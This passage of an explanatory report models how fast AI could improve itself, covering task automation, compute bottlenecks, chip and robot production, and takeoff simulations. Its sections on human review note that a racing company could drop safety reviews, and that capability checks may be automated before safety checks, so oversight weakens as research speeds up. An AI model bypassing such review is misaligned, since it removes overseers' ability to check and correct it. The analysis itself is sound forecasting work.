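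The table also suggests that human-only tasks can hold research back for years and then stop doing so quite suddenly. If AI takes over another ten percentage points of research tasks every year, then at σ = 0.61 the ceiling is only about six times human output after five years. It reaches about 370 times after nine years and disappears in the tenth. The last tasks are probably the hardest to automate, which would lengthen the final stage, but a long period of modest gains is still weak evidence that gains will stay modest.

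### Why acceleration needs both kinds of progress

A laboratory approaches its ceiling only with an enormous amount of AI work. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives about 11 times human output when the AI does as much work as ten times the human staff. Output rises to about 68 times the human level when the AI does as much work as a hundred times the staff, and to about 207 times when it does as much as a thousand times the staff.

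If AI can do only half of the tasks, AI work equal to a hundred times the human staff gives about 5.5 times human output. Making the AI another hundred times as efficient raises this only to 5.9, because the human researchers are already the limit. Output is also limited if AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient. With AI work equal to ten times the staff, output can never exceed 11 times what people produce alone, because the laboratory would just be spreading the same workforce over more tasks.

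To find out whether research can accelerate, Tadepalli links both kinds of progress to the level of AI technology, A. Each rise in A shrinks the human-only share of tasks in proportion to A^(−μ) and raises efficiency in proportion to A^η. He then puts the resulting research output into the growth equation, with λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. In the long run, A keeps growing faster only if two conditions both hold:

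λη > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β

For example, suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and η = 1. Each doubling of A then doubles the amount of AI work but makes each further percentage gain in A about 41% harder. If μ is 0.2, the same doubling shrinks the human-only share by 13% and raises the ceiling on research output by 32%. That is less than the 41% increase in difficulty, so progress eventually slows even though the amount of AI work keeps doubling. If μ is 0.3, the ceiling rises by 52% and progress can accelerate.

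In Tadepalli's model, acceleration is possible even though AI never does every task. The fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year depends on technological progress, so faster research brings faster automation, and the human-only share can shrink quickly enough to stop limiting acceleration before it reaches zero. Aghion and colleagues reached a stricter result because that fraction is fixed in their model.

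### What the historical trends imply

Dividing the left-hand side of each condition by β gives two measures, efficiency returns and capability returns, which must both exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the r from the earlier estimates, applied to the efficiency of running AI rather than training it. Capability returns are how many times the ceiling on research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

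Tadepalli estimates the capability returns using time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software rather than more computing power. He also estimates how people divide their working time between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

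These figures imply that better software raises the ceiling on research output about twentyfold a year, while the number of researchers at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The first is a little over four doublings and the second about one and a quarter, and dividing one by the other gives capability returns of 3.45. For efficiency, Tadepalli's central estimate is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the growth in researchers. He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs from ranges around his estimates.

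| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

AI progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations because both returns exceed 1. In another 37%, AI takes over tasks quickly enough but its efficiency improves too slowly. Human-only tasks are the only obstacle in 7%, and both obstacles are present in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the input ranges, which Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration.

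If these estimates are right, slow gains in efficiency are more likely than people to stop the acceleration. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and on the central estimates, cutting them by about 6% would prevent acceleration. Researchers' measurements of efficiency are also the weakest. Half of Tadepalli's estimate comes from the falling cost of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions, which implies a 3.2-fold gain each year. One of the three other sources implies a gain of only about 9% a year. Used alone, the higher figure would give efficiency returns of 1.36 and the lower one about 0.1.

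The capability estimate looks safer, but it rests on a small sample. Tadepalli measures how working time is spread across long tasks from METR's tests, and only 15 of the tasks he uses took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last months. When he includes all tasks longer than an hour, each doubling of the horizon automates much less of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If σ is also 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the returns fall below 0.8, and human-only tasks would prevent acceleration.

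The kind of task also matters. METR acknowledges that its tests differ from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. An AI that can do a well-specified 16-hour task may still be unable to decide which project the laboratory should pursue, even if a person could decide in 16 minutes. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so his estimate misses short tasks that people must still do for reasons other than length.

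He also assumes that a laboratory uses chips only to run AI researchers. Real laboratories also need them for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of chips for those uses could stop an acceleration that his conditions allow. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing research directions, he would count this only as a gain in efficiency, so he misses an acceleration driven by superhuman judgement. He also assumes that AI never takes over all of the research, though some experts expect this within a few years. His conditions concern what happens in the long run, so they can't be used to estimate how many years people might hold progress back first.

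### Which tasks stay human

The evidence on which research tasks will stay human longest is mostly indirect. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, lists three conditions under which AI does especially well: a huge number of possible designs, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulation. In drug discovery, this makes AI better suited to generating candidate molecules than to choosing which disease mechanism to target. In AI research, it makes AI well suited to speeding up a training program, since a computer can test and time thousands of versions.

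The choice of research problem is much harder to score. A research direction may take months to pay off, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Results are also difficult to judge. If a new training method raises a model's test score, someone has to work out whether the model has improved or the method has exploited a flaw in the test.

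These tasks take up a small part of a researcher's week, but they can still tightly limit how fast research goes. Suppose researchers spend 5% of their time interpreting experiments. If AI does everything else, they can interpret at most 20 times as many experiments by doing it full time. Beyond that, they have to interpret each experiment less carefully or leave the extra ones waiting.

The need for approval can also hold up research. Benjamin Jones describes an economics project using US government data, for which researchers must get the Census Bureau's permission before they start and complete a disclosure process before they publish. More capable researchers would still have to do both. AI companies can have similar requirements, such as a safety review before they use a new model or a manager's consent before they commit a large share of their chips to one experiment.

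The phrase "human in the loop" covers both people who approve a step and people who do work that AI cannot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who describes AI as improving itself autonomously should specify how much people are involved and where. It also matters why they are involved. A laboratory may need a person because AI would do the task worse, or it may keep a person on a task AI could do because the company or its customers want a human to decide, or because the law requires it.

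The need for people shrinks as AI improves, but a rule that a person must approve something stays until somebody changes it. Such a rule adds more waiting time than labour, so hiring more people may not help. If every new model needs a two-week review, the company can complete at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast its AI works. The review sets a minimum for generation time, the factor Ord found so important, and it is one of the few such minimums that people can set deliberately.

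A fixed period of human review slows research proportionally more as AI gets faster. If developing a new model takes ten weeks, a two-week review lengthens the cycle by a fifth. If AI cuts the development time to one day, the review takes up 14 of every 15 days, and a company that drops it can go 15 times as fast. A company in a close race would be more tempted to do so than one with a comfortable lead. Choosing to keep humans involved can therefore keep a takeoff soft for as long as every company does so, but one company's decision to stop could make it hard. Outsiders who measured progress while the reviews were in place would see little sign of how fast the research could go without them.

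### Designing the person out

A more basic objection to the weak-link models is that they take the list of tasks as given. Jones and Tonetti assume that production always involves the same tasks and that inventions only provide new ways of doing them. Their example is tilling the soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But some farmers have stopped tilling and sow seed directly into unploughed ground. AI might similarly change the research process so that it no longer needs the human steps.

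Some human steps would be easy to remove because they exist only to suit people. AI researchers that share a complete record of their work would have less need for meetings, presentations and carefully written papers. Brute force could replace other steps. If people now choose the ten most promising ideas out of a hundred, a laboratory with enough AI labour and chips could try all hundred and keep whatever worked. In Tadepalli's model, these changes would mean a smaller human-only share or a higher σ, and either would raise the ceiling. His estimates come from tasks that people designed for people, so they could understate how quickly the ceiling will rise.

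Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030, but that most of them will be things like energy rather than human labour. This is one person's judgement, but trying all hundred ideas does illustrate the trade-off, because the laboratory needs less human judgement and far more computing power.

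Companies have redesigned their work around new machines many times since 1950 without an explosion in productivity growth, so redesign has not been a quick way around weak links. But people did all of that redesigning, at human speed and in organisations full of other people. AI that could redesign its own research process would face fewer of these delays, particularly in a laboratory where most of the work is already done in software.

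Redesign works best where a machine can check the result. A laboratory that lets AI choose its experiments can train the resulting model and see whether it writes better code. It has no equally quick way to see whether the model will behave safely in situations that nobody has tested. Laboratories may therefore be able to make AI more capable without people well before they can make sure it is safe without them. If they stop using human judgement for both at once, research will speed up as the checks on it weaken.

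## Computing power, factories and robots as limits

A laboratory that no longer needed people would still need chips to run experiments. AI researchers might propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but the laboratory would have to train models to find out which changes work, and each trial would occupy chips for hours or weeks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves open whether a shortage of chips would stop progress. The answer again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and computing power for experiments.

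### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analyses how σ affects progress when AI can do all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for the missing chips, and progress keeps accelerating whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because even a fixed team of people would then make progress at an ever-increasing rate.

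When σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight in research. Suppose researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. The returns to research are then 2, more than enough for progress to accelerate. But if labour has a weight of 0.4 and computing power has the other 0.6, λ in effect falls to 0.4, which is less than β, so progress fades.

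To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should use far more of it per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, chip rental prices from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements or, where these didn't exist, from job advertisements and salary websites.

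Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the companies used about 2.58% more computing power per employee. This is what would happen if the two were good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. In that case, experiments become more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much. When they measured computing power by the number of such experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

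The following table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. It uses Whitfill and Wu's equation and assumes the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 15 | about 270 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
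| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

The values in the bottom three rows are fairly close with ten times the labour, but differ more than twentyfold with a thousand times. A company could therefore learn little from watching its first AI researchers at work about how much chips would limit it later.

Whitfill and Wu got the 0.89 in the table by recalculating their first estimate with a different measure of chip prices. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the dividing line at 1, and 0.89 is too close to 1 for the data to show which side is right. They also point out that if the first estimate described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely.

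The near-zero estimate is no more reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so their data contain no case of a laboratory adapting to having more or fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, which makes the ratio nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu couldn't check whether it had.

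### Can small experiments replace large ones?

With the computing power of one full training run, a laboratory can run a single full-sized trial or a thousand trials a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu point out that shrinking trials by a fixed ratio doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. A laboratory that always tests ideas at a thousandth of full size still has to make its tests bigger as its models grow. To escape this limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-sized results from small tests, or at choosing which tests to run.

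There is some evidence that small tests miss important ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report research by Gundlach and others in which better methods cut the computing power needed for the main stage of training by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest. Some advances evidently help mainly at large scale, so a laboratory that judged them by one small trial might discard them. Whitfill and Wu mention that methods suited to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, might work badly for the much larger GPT-4.

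Small trials can still show something about how a method will perform at larger scale. If a new method saves 1% of the computing power in a tiny model, 2% in one ten times the size and 4% in one ten times larger again, the trend is more promising than any single result. AI could run many such series and stop the poor ones early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on computing power as mixed because nobody knows how far small trials can replace large ones. It is also unknown whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an acceleration.

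Eth and Davidson think that the first AI able to automate its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months, without more computing power. This would require AIs doing the research to learn far more from roughly the same number of experiments. If they can't, the speed of takeoff depends on how quickly the world can produce more and better chips.

### Software, chip design and chip production

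*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips and helping to manufacture more chips. The gains multiply, so if software becomes twice as efficient, each chip becomes twice as fast and the number of chips doubles, the world can run eight times as much AI.

| Loop | What goes in | Length of one round today | Where people are needed |
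|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Research labour, computing power for experiments | Hours for surrounding tools, weeks or months for a newly trained model | Choosing research directions, judging results, approving new models |
| Better chips | Design labour, simulations, test production | Months or years for a design, longer for a new manufacturing process | Physical tests, tuning production lines |
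| More chips | Factories, specialised machines, materials, electricity | Years for a new chip factory | Construction, installation, transport, maintenance |

Existing factories can often make improved chip designs without new production lines. But a factory takes roughly three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished advanced chips, which must then be tested and installed. Even if AI could design a chip in a day, each round of improvement would still take more than three months, and a design error could mean restarting the production run. Improving the manufacturing process is slower because engineers have to try out new materials and machines as well as new designs.

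The production loop can continue after designers run out of ways to improve a chip, because the world can keep building factories. It is also the hardest loop to keep inside one organisation, because chip production depends on suppliers in many countries, whereas a company can improve software in its own data centre. This affects whether a leader can pull away from its rivals.

People who expect a hard takeoff usually think the software loop is enough to cause one. If chip production also has to grow, AI must speed up research and also mining, construction and manufacturing, which still employ very large numbers of people.

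### Physical production with AI in charge

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could transform physical production in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then direct robots that build more robots, and eventually design much smaller and faster machinery.

AI could direct human workers before capable robots exist. For example, it could watch through a camera on a new electrician's headset, explain each step and catch mistakes. It could also schedule deliveries so that no crew stood idle. If AI had taken over most office work, many more people would be available for physical jobs. Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI-directed labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Output would rise that much if, for example, twice as many people did physical work, each produced two and a half times as much per hour, and better technology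 doubled output again.

But workers also need machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder used American industrial data to calculate how fast factories and equipment could reproduce themselves if labour cost nothing. If plants kept their present operating hours and all output went into new factories and equipment, the stock would double in 1.1 years. Growing tenfold at that rate would take almost four years, and the economy would first have to shift towards the industries that make machines. So besides well-directed workers, a tenfold rise within a few years would require plants to run longer hours or AI to get much more out of each machine.

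### Robots that build robots

When robots do the physical work, the number of people no longer limits output. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using current technology could double about once a year, and Binder independently tested an estimate of about this size. For 398 American industries, he combined what each industry buys from the others with the equipment it uses and how fast that equipment wears out. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel and electronics.

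Economists call the result the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting everything it makes. Suppose $100 million of factories and machines could produce $70 million of new ones a year, while $9 million wore out in that time. The stock would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, which is also Binder's figure for free labour at present operating hours.

Binder finds that a humanoid robot costing $30,000 to make would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked almost continuously, doing about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. The $30,000 price assumes mass production, since robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Binder also has to guess how much computation can match a human brain. At his central estimate, one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers.

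He then added the main obstacles one at a time. The table shows doubling times for plants that run day and night with normal pauses for maintenance, and for plants that never stop. Each row includes everything above it.

| | Day and night, with pauses | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
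| Delays in building and delivery | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Consumption makes the largest difference, but rivalry could lead countries to consume less. In Binder's example, two countries start level and can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other consumes half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. A country that feared its neighbour would find it hard to keep consuming half its output.

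The table assumes that machines do all the work and that technology doesn't improve. Growth would be faster with better technology and slower with incomplete automation, and Binder's figures can't show how much automation to expect. He argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI able to do all cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is fairly straightforward to build. A reader who shared Fin Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder online objected that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

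This objection is fair, because robots that could handle 95% of building work would still leave crews waiting for people to do the rest. Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but he says that economists who forecast slow growth should then defend that claim about technology, because the physical economy could grow much faster. His evidence for this narrower point is strong. The purchases and equipment in his tables are real, and his estimated doubling time of one or two years holds under large changes to most of his assumptions. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computation, doubling at present operating hours would take 2.1 years. However, the computation estimate he uses has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, which is much wider than tenfold.

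Smaller machinery could shorten the doubling time further. A tiny machine contains little material and its parts travel short distances, so it could copy itself faster than a large factory, which has to make and move tonnes of material. Some bacteria can divide in about twenty minutes when they have plenty of food, which shows that fast copying is physically possible. But bacteria copy only themselves, in warm water with the right nutrients, and nobody has built general-purpose machinery that reproduces on that scale. This last stage of Davidson and Hadshar's sequence is therefore much more speculative than robot factories, which could use machines that already exist.

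### Building times, electricity and chips

Construction time slows growth less than its full length would suggest. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years, and advanced chip factories are among the slowest to build and equip. Binder counts only about half of the building time as delay, because builders commit materials gradually, some of them just before the factory opens. If every structure in the economy took four years to build, the average delay would be about two years, and with quick equipment deliveries his model would still give a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

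That figure describes an economy already growing at full speed, in which new factories open every month because builders started them years before. It is a poor guide to the start of a takeoff, when nobody has started the extra factories yet. Even if AI could design a perfect chip factory within a week, somebody would still have to build it. Machinery would grow from 1.1% of the American economy today to 17% in Binder's fastest-growing scenario, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Binder finds that the whole shift would take several years.

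The industries in Binder's tables are also broad averages, which can hide shortages of particular products. An economy could double its output of machinery every year and still lack the few specialised machines that print advanced chips. Its supply of computing power would then grow only as fast as one supplier could expand, even if steel, vehicles and buildings were plentiful.

Electricity is a more general constraint. By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts, so a million such servers would need 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. On his central estimate, those servers could do the work of more than a hundred million people. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computation, they could replace only a little over a million people, and power would become scarce much sooner.

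Factories and robots need energy too. Binder calculates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's remaining oil, and he considers burning coal on that scale catastrophic for the climate. With plants running day and night, switching entirely to solar power and batteries at the prices expected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years, excluding construction delays. With nuclear power it would be about 1.4 years. Metals are a smaller problem, because mining most of them would take only 1.5 to 3 times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings.

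By September 2026, energy and building times had not stopped the supply of AI chips from growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This is faster than anything in Binder's table except a factory system that never stops and has free or nearly free labour. But while the AI industry is small, it can grow this fast by taking workers, electricity and investment from the rest of the economy. If spending on chips were 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed world output in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit computing power.

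### How revenue buys computing power

Revenue from better AI can fund its further expansion. A company that releases a better model attracts more customers, spends the revenue on chips, and uses the chips to train the next model, test new methods and run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening inside individual AI companies. Part of the loop doesn't require better methods, because a larger training run improves the model, which brings in more revenue to pay for a still larger run. Extra business also generates data the company can train on.

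A single laboratory with new revenue can usually get more chips by outbidding another buyer. If every laboratory doubles its budget in the same month, factories still produce the same number of chips that month, so prices rise. Over several years, high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. The revenue loop therefore works quickly for one company but slowly for the whole industry, because the industry can't add chips faster than factories make them.

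Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models finds that self-reproducing machines would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the two reinforce each other. In its model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even when no single effect is strong enough alone.

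A simplified example with two loops shows why. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and K the amount of computing power, both starting at 1:

dA/dt = c · A^0.8 · K^0.3

dK/dt = c · K^0.8 · A^0.3

Each loop slows when the other input stays fixed. If only software improves, its growth follows the earlier case with an exponent of 0.8, in which each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The same is true if only computing power grows, because the revenue it generates can pay for more computing power, but with diminishing returns.

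The exponent of 0.3 connects the loops. Doubling computing power speeds up software progress by 23% because laboratories can run more experiments, and doubling software efficiency speeds up chip purchases by 23% because better AI earns more. When A and K rise together, their exponents add to 1.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. The table gives the length of each doubling of A in months, with c chosen so that the first doubling takes a year when only software improves.

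| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves, computing power fixed | 12.0 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 242 |
| Both grow | 10.8 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 81 |

A thousandfold improvement takes about twenty years in the first row and under seven in the second. Two loops that each fade alone produce accelerating growth together only if the product of the two connecting exponents is larger than the product of the amounts by which the loops fall short of 1. Here the first product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so growth accelerates. If the connecting exponents were only 0.1, the first product would be 0.01. Software and computing power would still help each other, but both would eventually slow down.

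For larger numbers of loops, Davidson and colleagues put all such exponents into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which acts as the exponent of the whole system. In the two-loop example it is 1.1, and any value above 1 produces acceleration. A little automation outside software can therefore have a large effect. In their simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks AI cannot yet do need not prevent this if AI takes them over quickly enough.

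The exponents in the example are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown. Cunningham and colleagues list five quantities that someone would have to measure, including how much extra output better AI produces and how much extra experiments speed up research. They leave the economic loops out of their main estimate, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

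In the equations, revenue also becomes working chips immediately. If new computing power took three years to arrive, software in the example would have to run on the original chips until then and would complete fewer than three doublings, each slower than the last. Progress would begin to speed up only after the new chips arrived. Economic loops can therefore restart a takeoff that software alone could not sustain, but this takes years. If software can keep accelerating on existing chips, AI might far exceed people before the first new factory opens.

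## How long the transition lasts in full simulations

Software, chips, investment and human labour all affect one another, so equations for only one or two of them can't give the length of a takeoff. Several researchers have built simulations that combine them. The central results mostly fall between one year and a few years, but they cover different parts of the transition, and a result is sometimes shorter only because the measurement starts at a later point.

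### From 20% of tasks to all of them

The oldest of these simulations is the Full Takeoff Model, described in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts as automatable once organisations could profitably have AI do it within a year of making this a priority, and once there are enough chips to replace the people who do it. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

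The period he studies ends when AI matches human professionals at every cognitive task, which is roughly where takeoff in the usual sense begins. His main result is therefore about the approach to human-level AI.

Davidson calculates the duration by dividing a distance by a speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. His best guess is that AI able to do all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, but he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. GPT-3 had about 300 times the training computing power of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more steps of that size might be enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would make the distance about 100,000-fold. The relationship between brain size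 and intelligence suggests only about a hundredfold, but that comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, and AI might do a fifth of human work long before it could do the rest.

The speed of the transition depends on better software, cheaper chips and larger budgets. Developers can quickly increase effective compute tenfold by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, but they can't keep doing this. After that, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's simple calculation, so the remaining thousandfold increase takes seven or eight years. Modelling investment and its bottlenecks more fully lengthens the estimate to about 12 years. If AI also takes over a growing share of research and other work, the estimate falls to about five years.

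Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median transition lasted 2.9 years. It lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median is shorter than his best-guess run partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. If AI that can do everything is fairly easy to train, the gap between the 20% mark and that level cannot be enormous. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already speeding up its own development when the transition begins.

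The result is most sensitive to how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do everything. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations using the methods of 2020, and he gave a 50% chance that the transition would take less than three years. With a median of 10^31, he would have raised that chance to 70%. A lower requirement limits the distance between the 20% mark and AI that can do everything. Developers also reach the 20% mark while using only a small share of the world's chips, so they can still expand quickly by buying more.

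Davidson guessed that the next stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would take less than a year. He reasoned that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and AI could multiply software research effort more than tenfold. This estimate is much rougher than the simulation's. If researchers duplicate a lot of work (λ = 0.5), ten times the effort makes research only about three times as fast, so software efficiency would double about three times in the first year.

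### Faster AI and slower growth

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI combines a similar model of AI development with a more detailed model of the economy. Davidson assumed that investment would speed up once AI could do about 6% of tasks. GATE instead calculates investment by weighing what people could consume now against what they could produce later. It also includes adjustment costs, which make very rapid expansion expensive.

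GATE is mainly a tool for comparing scenarios, and users can change its assumptions in an interactive version. With its median settings, AI can do everything in 2034, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has built its own takeoff models. This date depends heavily on an estimate of training requirements based on comparisons with the human brain, which Davidson also used. His model originally put the same milestone at around 2040, but computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected, and updated versions put it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model is meant to describe accurately what happens after AI has fully automated AI research.

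The economic side of the simulations also shows how AI's abilities can jump while world output changes gradually. Machines and equipment still limit production even when AI can do all the thinking. Davidson's self-described "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would raise output about sixfold but make chip research about a hundred times as fast.

The Full Takeoff Model also tracks what AI could do if organisations adopted it, rather than how much they use it. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. But he expected about ten years between AI doing 20% of the work and AI doing more than 95%, if people kept control of it. Adoption takes longer because firms need time to install new technology, workers and companies resist being replaced, and people may not want to hand over important decisions.

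If a sixfold rise in output took ten years, the economy would grow by about 20% a year and double in just under four years. By Christiano's economic test, this would be a slow takeoff, even though AI had gone from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years. Output could also jump later, if a company kept its best AI for its own research and released it only when it was far better than people.

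### After AI can do the research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden later studied the period after full automation in more detail. They start from the point when AI can do all AI research, and they keep the number of chips fixed. They estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into a single year, rather than how long AI would take to reach a particular level of ability. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20%.

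These probabilities depend on how much full automation speeds up research at first, on the returns to research, r, and on how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The last of these is especially uncertain. Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain, then asked others to review the results. He later agreed with a reader that the real uncertainty was much larger than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also include closer limits, so it is a clearer reason to raise the 20% than the 60%.

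Whether several years of progress in one year is enough to reach superintelligence depends on how much progress superintelligence requires. If it is five ordinary years of progress beyond the first AI that can automate research, compressing three years into one would still leave AI well short of it.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts do have a fixed endpoint. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, along with a separate forecast of how long takeoff would last. That forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a coding staff 30 times the size of the project's own, in which everyone is as good as the project's best coder and works 30 times as fast. In the central case, superintelligence follows about a year later.

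The forecasters divided the path to superintelligence into milestones. They estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up the work. If people alone would need ten years for one stage, and AI made research five times as fast at the start and 20 times as fast at the end, the stage would take between six months and two years. The forecasters assumed a fixed supply of chips. They estimated diminishing returns crudely, by working backwards from their guess about the first stage, so that guess had a large effect on the whole forecast. With their median inputs, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

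### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. Its takeoff begins with an automated coder, an AI that can replace all the human coders at a leading company. This milestone is easier than the superhuman coder because the AI can use more computing power. The next major milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary as well. The endpoint is an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional.

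The main driver of takeoff in this model is research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select useful experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster, but its chip supply soon limits progress. Better taste lets it learn more from each experiment, so progress can keep accelerating on the same chips if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

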